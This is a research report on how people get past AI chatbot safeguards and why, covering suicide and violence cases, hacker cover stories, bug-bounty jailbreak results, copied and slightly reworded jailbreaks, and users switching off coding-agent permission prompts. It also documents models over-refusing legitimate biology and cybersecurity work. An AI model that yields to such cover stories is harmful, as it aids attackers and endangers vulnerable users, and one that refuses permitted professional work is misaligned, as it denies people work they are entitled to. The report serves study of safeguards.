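Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line a hundred times and still answer the next question. Even by the family's account, Adam got past a safeguard at least once by giving a false reason, which this report counts as circumvention. But he needed no skill to do it, and the family describes many other harmful answers he got without disguising anything. Whether the chatbot caused his death is a separate question that may be impossible to answer from the chat logs alone.

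A 16-year-old in Hampshire, England, similarly got past ChatGPT's safeguards by falsely claiming that his questions were for research, according to *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views, so it is weaker evidence than a court record.

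*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints, filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and say that some of the guardrails are easy to circumvent. These are allegations, and lawyers trying to win a case naturally choose the worst examples they can find.

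Some cases also never lead to lawsuits. The Raines say they would never have known about ChatGPT's role if they had not searched Adam's devices after his death. Other families may not have looked, or may have found nothing because the conversations had been deleted. People who came close to harm and recovered are even less likely to appear in court. The number of lawsuits is therefore a very poor measure of how many distressed people get past safeguards, or of how many people safeguards have helped.

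Researchers can avoid some of these problems by posing as users. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had researchers pose as vulnerable teenagers and ask ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. The group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. The chatbot typically gave a warning and then supplied a detailed plan. OpenAI said its work on such conversations was continuing. The test suggests that the mixture of warnings and help in the Raine complaint was not unique to one user, though CCDH both chose the questions and judged the answers.

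### Criminals, propagandists and armed groups

Much of the evidence about criminals who misuse AI comes from the companies that caught them, because criminals have good reason to avoid interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking and political manipulation. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that such groups mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had.

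Much of that work may not require a jailbreak. A fraudster who wants a polite email translated into German is making a common office request, and a propagandist who wants fifty cheerful posts about a politician could pass for an ordinary campaign worker. The model has little reason to refuse either of them, so the provider can catch them only from information about the account, such as who runs it or what else that person is doing.

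Hackers are more likely to meet refusals. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group split its work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and posed as a legitimate security company testing its defences. These attackers had the skill to run a large hacking operation but got past Claude's refusals by lying to it, so even technically skilled people evidently use a verbal bypass when one works.

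The evidence on armed groups is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that at least one group considers the skill worth teaching. The reports do not show how often its members succeed, or whether the AI's answers helped them.

A violent person may also use a chatbot without any known jailbreak. *Killer Apps*, a page on the website beSpacific, quotes CCDH's account of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and the attack came months later. OpenAI had done the hard part by identifying a dangerous user, but a ban could only remove that user's access to the chatbot.

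Company reports cover only the people whom the companies noticed and chose to write about. They will leave out careful criminals and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. A longer report doesn't necessarily mean more abuse, since the company may have looked harder. State-backed hackers are probably over-represented because they make more interesting reading than a man trying to frighten a former girlfriend. The companies also have a commercial interest in publishing cases, because each one advertises that they are watching for abuse.

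Inie and colleagues interviewed people who were happy to talk about what they did, while threat reports describe people who were trying to hide it, so the two sources are biased in opposite directions. Combining them would not represent the whole population, because nobody knows how likely either kind of person was to be included. Grosse and Ebert's survey comes closest to a representative sample, but it is least informative about the rare users who mean harm.

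### How much harmful help needed no bypass?

Counting jailbreaks leaves out people who asked for something harmful and got it without needing one. To test how easily that could happen, researchers from CCDH and CNN opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. They worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says that the researchers posed as users signalling an interest in violence. The chatbots therefore had clues about the purpose of the questions, which someone giving a false reason would have tried to hide.

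Engadget reports that, across all ten chatbots, about 75% of responses gave what CCDH called "actionable assistance" and 12% discouraged violence. Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped.

| Chatbot | Result in the CCDH and CNN tests |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% of responses |
| Character.AI | Actively encouraged violence in seven instances |
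| Snapchat My AI | Refused to assist most of the time |
| Claude | Refused most of the time, and discouraged violence in 76% of responses |

The differences between chatbots matter more than the average. The average weights every chatbot equally, although far more people use ChatGPT than Replika, so it does not estimate what a typical teenager would experience. Claude usually refused when given the same scenarios as Perplexity, which makes it hard to argue that the requests were too ambiguous for any chatbot to recognise.

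It is less clear how much harm this help could do. ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user asking about school violence, and Character.AI supplied the address of a political party's headquarters. Anyone could find these with a search engine, so such answers give an attacker little extra help, even if a decent person would have refused to provide them. Other answers went further. DeepSeek gave advice on choosing a rifle and wished the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!", and Gemini commented on how to make a bomb attack on a synagogue more lethal. A percentage that puts a map and advice on killing in the same category cannot measure how much more dangerous the chatbots would have made a real attacker.

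CCDH campaigns against online harm and had a reason to pick scenarios that would produce alarming results. Its testers were also posing as 13-year-olds, so the tests show what the chatbots would do when asked, but not how many real 13-year-olds ask. Most of those who do ask may never intend to act on the answer.

The test still changes how to read the evidence about jailbreakers. If a chatbot answers three quarters of such requests without refusing, most of the people it helps will never have had to get around a refusal. They would not appear among the 231 people in Grosse and Ebert's study, who had all met a refusal first, and a provider searching its logs for jailbreaks would miss them too. Even a perfect defence against clever wording would not stop most of the harmful help such a chatbot gives. The same defence would matter much more on a chatbot that usually refuses plain requests, because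 people who want help with violence have to get around a refusal there.

The companies said the results were out of date. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. Models change quickly, so the percentages from late 2025 should not be taken as measurements of the chatbots available a year later. Someone would have to run the same scenarios again to find out whether the new ones do better.

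## Do needless refusals and approval requests lead users to bypass AI safeguards?

People who use AI coding agents often switch off controls that keep interrupting them. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, started with its permission prompts turned off. There is much less evidence about refusals. AI models still refuse a lot of legitimate work, and some people who are refused try again or disguise what they want. But no study seems to have tested whether needless refusals make people more likely to do this.

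### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Researchers measure false refusals by sending a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it declines. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several collections of such requests. A reply counted as a refusal only if two other AI models both classified it as one. The six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the 250 requests in XSTest, an early collection, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one.

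Both collections consist of requests chosen to confuse a model, so 45% is not an estimate of the share of everyday requests that fail. The figures also understate how often users would be blocked on these requests, because Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' separate classifiers apart from the models' own refusals, and a user can run into both.

Refusals are more common in biology, where innocent and dangerous work use the same methods. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with designing proteins, sending each request to each model five times. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target: a human protein with no known risk, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. The most permissive model refused 0.1% of the time and the strictest 94.6%. Since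 a third of the requests involved no known risk, the strictest model must have refused at least 83% of those.

Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests.

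Claude Fable 5 was stricter still. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a separate test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, sometimes handing over to a weaker model halfway through. Anthropic had intended much of this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the biology blocks by about 85%, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their research.

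When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. This probably weakens the incentive to look for a bypass, because a student with a question about cell division, for example, still gets an adequate answer. But the fallback doesn't help a drug developer who needs the stronger model.

### Professionals who meet a refusal

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens. It does not describe how the researchers responded.

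A Hacker News user, pell, did describe it in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. Claude had paused a chat over a question about how to develop a hantavirus vaccine. The user opened a new chat and asked about the virus first, which worked, but the vaccine question set off the filter again. Other users proposed asking in stages or continuing with an older model, which Claude's own message had suggested. They were swapping tips, much as office workers do about email filters, and none of them seems to have thought of this as attacking a safeguard.

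Security staff have a similar problem, because defending a computer system involves much of the same vocabulary as attacking one. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) gave models defensive tasks that the user was authorised to carry out. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (close its weak points) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Refusals went up when the user stated that they had authority. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treat a justification as a sign of an attacker.

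This seems to conflict with Irregular's test, in which changing the stated purpose turned a refusal into help. Both results could be right, since models and tasks differ. Either way, users learn to adjust what they tell the model. If explaining yourself makes things worse, an honest security engineer will leave the explanation out next time, and the model will have less information about who is asking. People will also supply whatever explanation works, whether or not it is true.

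### What people do after a refusal

When a model refuses a request, the user can rephrase it, invent a reason for it, go to another provider or give up, at least for the moment. Of these responses, only giving up has been measured on a large scale.

A model's answers vary by chance, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation as a natural experiment on logs of real conversations with 15 models. The analysis covered conversations in which moderation software rated the first request at least slightly risky. It compared people whose request the model happened to refuse with people whose near-identical request the model answered, and checked whether each person sent another message.

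Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. One of these was GPT-3.5-turbo, where the estimate was that a refusal made another message more likely, though with a wide margin of error. Kireyev attributed this to a group of users who kept retrying the refused request.

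These results are some evidence that people don't usually respond to a refusal by trying to overcome it. But the logs show only whether the conversation continued. People who left may have started a new chat, as the Hacker News user did, or switched to another company's chatbot, and those who stayed may have been inventing a cover story or may have changed the subject. The models are also old, and people may have learned new habits since.

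A user who simply repeats a refused request will sometimes get an answer. Jordan sent refused requests to the same models four more times and found that each model was inconsistent on between 9 and 144 of them, refusing on some attempts and answering on others. Users who succeed this way may conclude that refusals are not meant seriously.

Other researchers have simulated refused users rather than observing real ones. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recover after an unhelpful refusal, has a language model play the user and instructs it to rephrase, stall or respond in some other way. Because the simulated user rephrases on instruction, the benchmark can test how a model copes with rephrasing but can't measure how many people do it.

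There is better evidence that refusals annoy people. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 answers from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false, and in most versions of the experiment some were refusals. People liked refusals least, even though they could tell the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent, as one would expect if patience works like the compliance budget. However, the system refused for lack of knowledge, and the participants had no safeguard to get around.

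A safety refusal can also feel like an accusation. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support said that refusals left them feeling insulted and watched. One person had been thinking about the ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it could not break curses.

A complaint doesn't necessarily mean that a refusal was mistaken. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of chatbot guardrails, found that users with malicious intent reacted more negatively to justified refusals than well-meaning users did to mistaken ones. Users can also be furious with a chatbot without trying to bypass its safeguards.

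The survey by Grosse and Ebert comes closest to measuring circumvention. It found that two thirds of the people who had met a refusal had tried to get past one, but it did not separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. Testing the prediction from workplace security would require comparing how often people try to get past each kind, or checking whether attempts fall when a provider makes fewer mistaken refusals. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 made the second comparison possible, but only Anthropic has the logs needed to do it.

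Changing provider is the hardest response to observe, because each company sees only that a user has left or arrived. Switching must often work, since the models in Weidener and colleagues' test responded so differently. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes putting the same vaccine question to several models. Nobody knows how many scientists do the same after a refusal.

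### Approving without reading

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked all users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. How users responded to these prompts shows, in far more detail than any study of refusals, what people do when an AI product keeps interrupting legitimate work. It is not evidence about jailbreaks, because the prompts were mainly meant to protect users from the agent's mistakes, not to prevent misuse, and users were free to turn them off.

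Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval requests, and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can pay attention, but they may just prefer a different design.

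Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the test environment could not destroy anything of their own, but that can't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on.

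A permission prompt doesn't protect people who approve out of habit, because they approve dangerous commands as readily as safe ones. The habit is reasonable in the same way that Herley thought ignoring security advice was. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes five seconds and that one prompt in 10,000 involves a serious mistake. A user would have to read for about 14 hours to find one, which is worthwhile only if the mistake would take longer than that to repair. If software approved the safest 99% of commands and asked about the rest, the user would read for about eight minutes per mistake.

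Many users stop approval prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of those who run Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% whose rules have nearly the same effect. And 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, which has the word "dangerously" in its setting's name.

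Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in over 40%. Some of that difference may arise because people who dislike giving an agent free rein stop using the tool early. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each step in advance and now intervene when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible way to supervise, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted files.

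Anthropic's remedy is a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user. In August 2026 the company made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic published that figure while promoting the feature, but its engineers had also reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Few people seem to read prompts carefully after the fiftieth, but the engineers wrote that for someone who reads every one carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

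### What friction still prevents

Obstacles can put off dishonest users as well as honest ones. Kireyev treats the people who leave after a refusal as lost business, but all of them had made a request that looked at least slightly risky. Some presumably wanted something harmful, and the safeguard was meant to make them leave. The logs don't show which users had harmful aims and which were frustrated nurses.

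One commenter on the hantavirus thread defended the filter, arguing that nobody can tell an amateur disease researcher from a bioterrorist without an interview. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its broad biology block. Wrongly blocking a biologist wastes their time, but failing to block a dangerous request could help someone build a weapon. This is a good reason to accept many false refusals in a few dangerous subjects, but it does little to justify refusals where the worst outcome is mild.

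Intent was also hard to judge in a case reported in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic said scientists had got around its ban on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research to evade its safeguards. One had asked for help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. The company banned the accounts but was unsure what the scientists were trying to do. If they were developing weapons, the bans were justified and the disguise was an attack. They may equally have been ordinary researchers who lied because the truth would have got them blocked, in which case they resemble the clinicians who covered the sensors.

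If a model drops its refusal when given a good story, both legitimate and malicious users learn to tell one. A nurse who finds that mentioning her job gets her an answer will mention it every time, and a poisoner who has read her advice online will claim the same job. The claim is equally easy for both to make, so it can't distinguish them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes judging a request by its technical content, including how much it would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users need it. Campbell and colleagues want models to pay more attention to intent, because matching on content blocks the defenders. Content is harder to fake than a purpose, so judging by content seems safer when the two kinds of user need different things. When they need the same thing, the provider has to learn who is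 asking from outside the conversation, for instance through verified access.

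## How is the skill of circumvention distributed, and does it matter once methods are shared?

People with little or no experience of jailbreaking can often get past a weakly defended AI model. Hundreds of volunteers have attacked the best-defended models for thousands of hours and found only a handful of methods that work across a whole subject. The skill needed to bypass a safeguard therefore depends mostly on the safeguard. But people without that skill can copy a published method, which works until the provider blocks it.

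### Beginners against weak safeguards

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked each of them to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to help write a believable fake news story. Participants first rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who rated themselves 5 or lower as novices and the other 46 as experts. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples, and let people try as often as they liked.

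Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, as did 11 of the experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Nearly half the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to drop its restrictions, and those attempts failed too. Some novices never got anything. Others invented cover stories of a kind that the researchers had not seen in 448 jailbreaks collected online, and everyone who tried one got at least one detailed answer. The experts mostly imitated existing jailbreaks. On the whole, they got more detailed answers and succeeded more often than the novices.

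Experience helped, but people could manage without it. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help with their attempts. This made no significant difference, and Yu and colleagues think that's because people did well enough on their own.

GPT-3.5 was a weak model, though, and the task was easy to check, since anybody can judge a fake news story by reading it but not instructions for a chemical weapon. Participants also rated themselves, and all of them had used ChatGPT before, so none were complete beginners.

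Common techniques for getting around safeguards still worked on leading models in 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released that November, GAO's testers got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan physical attacks, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them with widely known methods. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were feasible. None of the information was new, but the models assembled it in hours, which GAO says could otherwise take weeks or months.

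GAO reported one planned attack for each platform, which shows that a bypass was possible but not how many ordinary users would find one. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Even so, 12 hours is a short time for someone intent on an attack, and the tests suggest that a suspended account may not delay them for long.

### Are jailbreaks more complicated than ordinary messages?

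*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for signs of sophistication in the text of real conversations. The study pooled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. It analysed a sample of 103,981 using twelve measures of complexity, including message length, variety of vocabulary and how well a small language model could predict the text.

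By these measures, jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversation. Creo and colleagues compared groups using Cliff's delta, the probability that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. Zero means no difference. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, which means a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

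They also tested whether complexity followed a power law, as personal wealth does, with a few jailbreaks vastly more elaborate than the typical one. None of the 36 combinations of complexity measure and conversation type fitted this pattern. Creo and colleagues conclude that the complexity of human-made jailbreaks has a practical ceiling, and that defenders need not expect an endless arms race with ordinary users. The missing power law is weak support for a ceiling, because other distributions also have long tails, and the lognormal they used for comparison has no upper limit either.

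A bigger problem is how Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software scored both the user's text and the model's reply above 0.5 for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. An exchange of insults would therefore count, but a polite request for help with a weapon probably would not, even if the model complied. They chose this definition because software cannot reliably measure intent in millions of conversations, but it means they mostly compared rude conversations with polite ones.

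The difference in length is larger when users label the jailbreaks themselves. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts that users of online forums and prompt-sharing websites had labelled as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens (word fragments), one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and they often grew longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

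Complicated wording is a poor measure of skill. A short jailbreak may take days to find, while a person who pastes in a long, elaborate one from a website has shown no skill. The conversation logs record what people typed, but not who thought of it or how many attempts failed first.

### The best-defended systems

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic invited people to get past the safeguards on a version of Claude. Classifiers screened requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, partly for their experience, and 183 took an active part. Each had to find a way to get answers to ten prohibited questions. They could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the model answered with at least half the detail that an unrestricted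 model would give.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this over two months (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report got all ten answers. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report got more than five. The best tester got only six across all their reports. Many of the better results came from exploiting the scoring. For instance, some testers made the question sound harmless, and others got the model to write so much that it mentioned enough of the expected facts to earn points.

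An attacker who gets detailed answers to six questions out of ten may still be unlikely to get all the help a weapons project requires. Sharma and colleagues model such a project as a series of steps that all have to work. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent and the attacker needs help with every one. A trained chemist might need help with only two steps, and would have a 36% chance of getting detailed answers to both. Subject expertise can therefore partly make up for a lack of skill at getting past the safeguard.

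The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Blocking that much makes any safeguard harder to beat, and no company could sell a product that did it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports on a public challenge held that February with a more practical version of the classifiers. Over seven days, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two days, and one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's method borderline universal.

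Success was therefore concentrated in about 1% of entrants. The true share was probably smaller, since Anthropic's chart shows all 339 passing the first question, which suggests that Anthropic did not count people who failed it. But the challenge was easier than a real attack. Entrants got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn this. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

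In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions in bounty programmes with eight questions. They called a bypass serious if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and universal if it got all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
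| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this time the safeguard's strength did not come from blocking nearly everything. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final version had been as weak as the first, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent.

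Participants found no universal jailbreak in the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known method worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Still, AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, and a determined criminal could easily spend seven hours on the task if skill were not an obstacle.

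In AISI's comparison, a model's capability, measured by its score on a hard science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The developer's effort on defences mattered more, and developers spread that effort unevenly across types of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

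This unevenness helps explain how GAO could get past Claude in under 12 hours when hundreds of people had struggled with Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers in the bounty programmes covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GAO asked about more conventional attacks, and the same model's safeguards can be very hard to beat on one subject and easy on another. GAO also needed only one usable plan, while the bounty hunters had to get detailed answers to a fixed list of questions.

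Cybersecurity safeguards seem to have become harder to circumvent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

### Skill or luck?

Four winners out of 339 entrants don't necessarily show that the talent is rare, because luck would also produce a few winners. If every entrant had the same small chance of success in each hour, somebody would still come first, and the winners might do no better than anyone else in the next contest.

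The hours reported for successful attacks have a similar problem, because they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. The person who found the only serious bypass in Anthropic's final version took 30 hours, but the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. That person may be an expert who could do it again in another 30 hours, or may have been lucky among many who were equally good.

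AISI's record is better evidence that the skill is real, because the same organisation kept succeeding against different systems. It tests with the companies' cooperation, which may help, but luck alone would not produce a perfect record against well-defended systems. Finding out how concentrated the skill is among the public would require tracking contestants across several contests to see whether the same people kept winning.

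### Somebody usually succeeds

Even if hardly anyone can get past a safeguard, somebody probably will if enough people try. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and N the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and people make 300,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. When the success rate p is small, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on the expected number of successes, pN (3 in this example).

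| Attempts | One in 100,000 succeeds | One in 1,000,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Making a safeguard ten times harder to beat therefore adds a good deal of protection at first, but ten times as many attempts cancel it out, and a popular chatbot can easily attract that many. The numbers in the first column are realistic. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version, and at that rate 300,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success, and the true rate could be five times higher or many times lower.

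Real attempts aren't independent. If a thousand people paste in the same published jailbreak and it fails once, it will probably fail nearly every time, so a thousand attempts have little more chance of producing a success than one. People who learn from their failures raise that chance, because their hundredth attempt is better than their first. Bans reduce the number of attempts to the extent that they keep people out.

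The formula also assumes that everyone is equally skilled. Suppose instead that 200 of the 300,000 attempts come from experts who succeed once in 100 tries, and the rest from amateurs who succeed once in a million. The chance that somebody succeeds is about 90%. It would still be 87% without the amateurs, but only 26% without the experts. So when skill is concentrated, whether anyone discovers a bypass depends largely on a few experts, and a provider can learn very little about that risk from the average user's ability.

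### Who makes the methods and who copies them

Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 803 accounts that had shared at least one. Of these, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, which suggests that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, posting about nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its methods to newer models.

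Those 28 accounts make up 3.5% of the total and, at nine jailbreaks each, would account for roughly 18% of the collection, so most jailbreaks came from other accounts. The figures track sharing by account, so they can't show who invented the jailbreaks. One person may run several accounts, and someone who posts 36 jailbreaks may have copied most of them.

Many of the jailbreaks were variations on one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity of wording into 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared each of these groups over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. They suggest that a jailbreak that works gets copied and modified, while one that doesn't soon disappears.

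New jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites became the main source, supplying more than three quarters of new jailbreaks. Some users there had begun to offer a model packaged with a jailbreak as a service, so that customers didn't have to handle the jailbreak themselves.

Microsoft described a more organised version in February 2025, when it named several members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Creators built tools for abusing AI services, and providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at different levels of service and price. The customers used them to make prohibited images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Only the creators in such a network need much technical skill.

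Copying a jailbreak can still take some judgement, because many don't work. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on shared jailbreaks often discussed whether they were effective. Even a well-publicised jailbreak may not work as claimed. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that, after a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the published answers had not come from that model and the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

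A jailbreak that works may still make the model less intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. With four choices per question, guessing would score 25%. A specialist might notice that the answers had become unreliable, but a novice following instructions for something dangerous probably would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

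Automation is taking over more of the work of jailbreaking. Yu and colleagues ran 766 failed attempts from their study through a tool that rephrased them automatically, and 729 then worked. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, can now plan and carry out jailbreaks of other models with little human help. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

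These tools let less skilled people do what once took an expert, but expertise still helps. FAR.AI, for instance, found that expert guidance yields roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Specialists also developed AISI's technique, which helps beginners only if someone releases a version they can run.

### How long a copied method lasts

Providers can also read public forums and patch the methods they find there. Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023 and found that about 71% of them succeeded on less than a tenth of attempts. Before that, providers had been slow to patch. Five of the jailbreaks had worked on at least 95% of attempts with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

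The November fix was also shallow, as it evidently relied on recognising particular wording. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the jailbreaks' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Someone copying a blocked method could therefore get it working again by making small changes.

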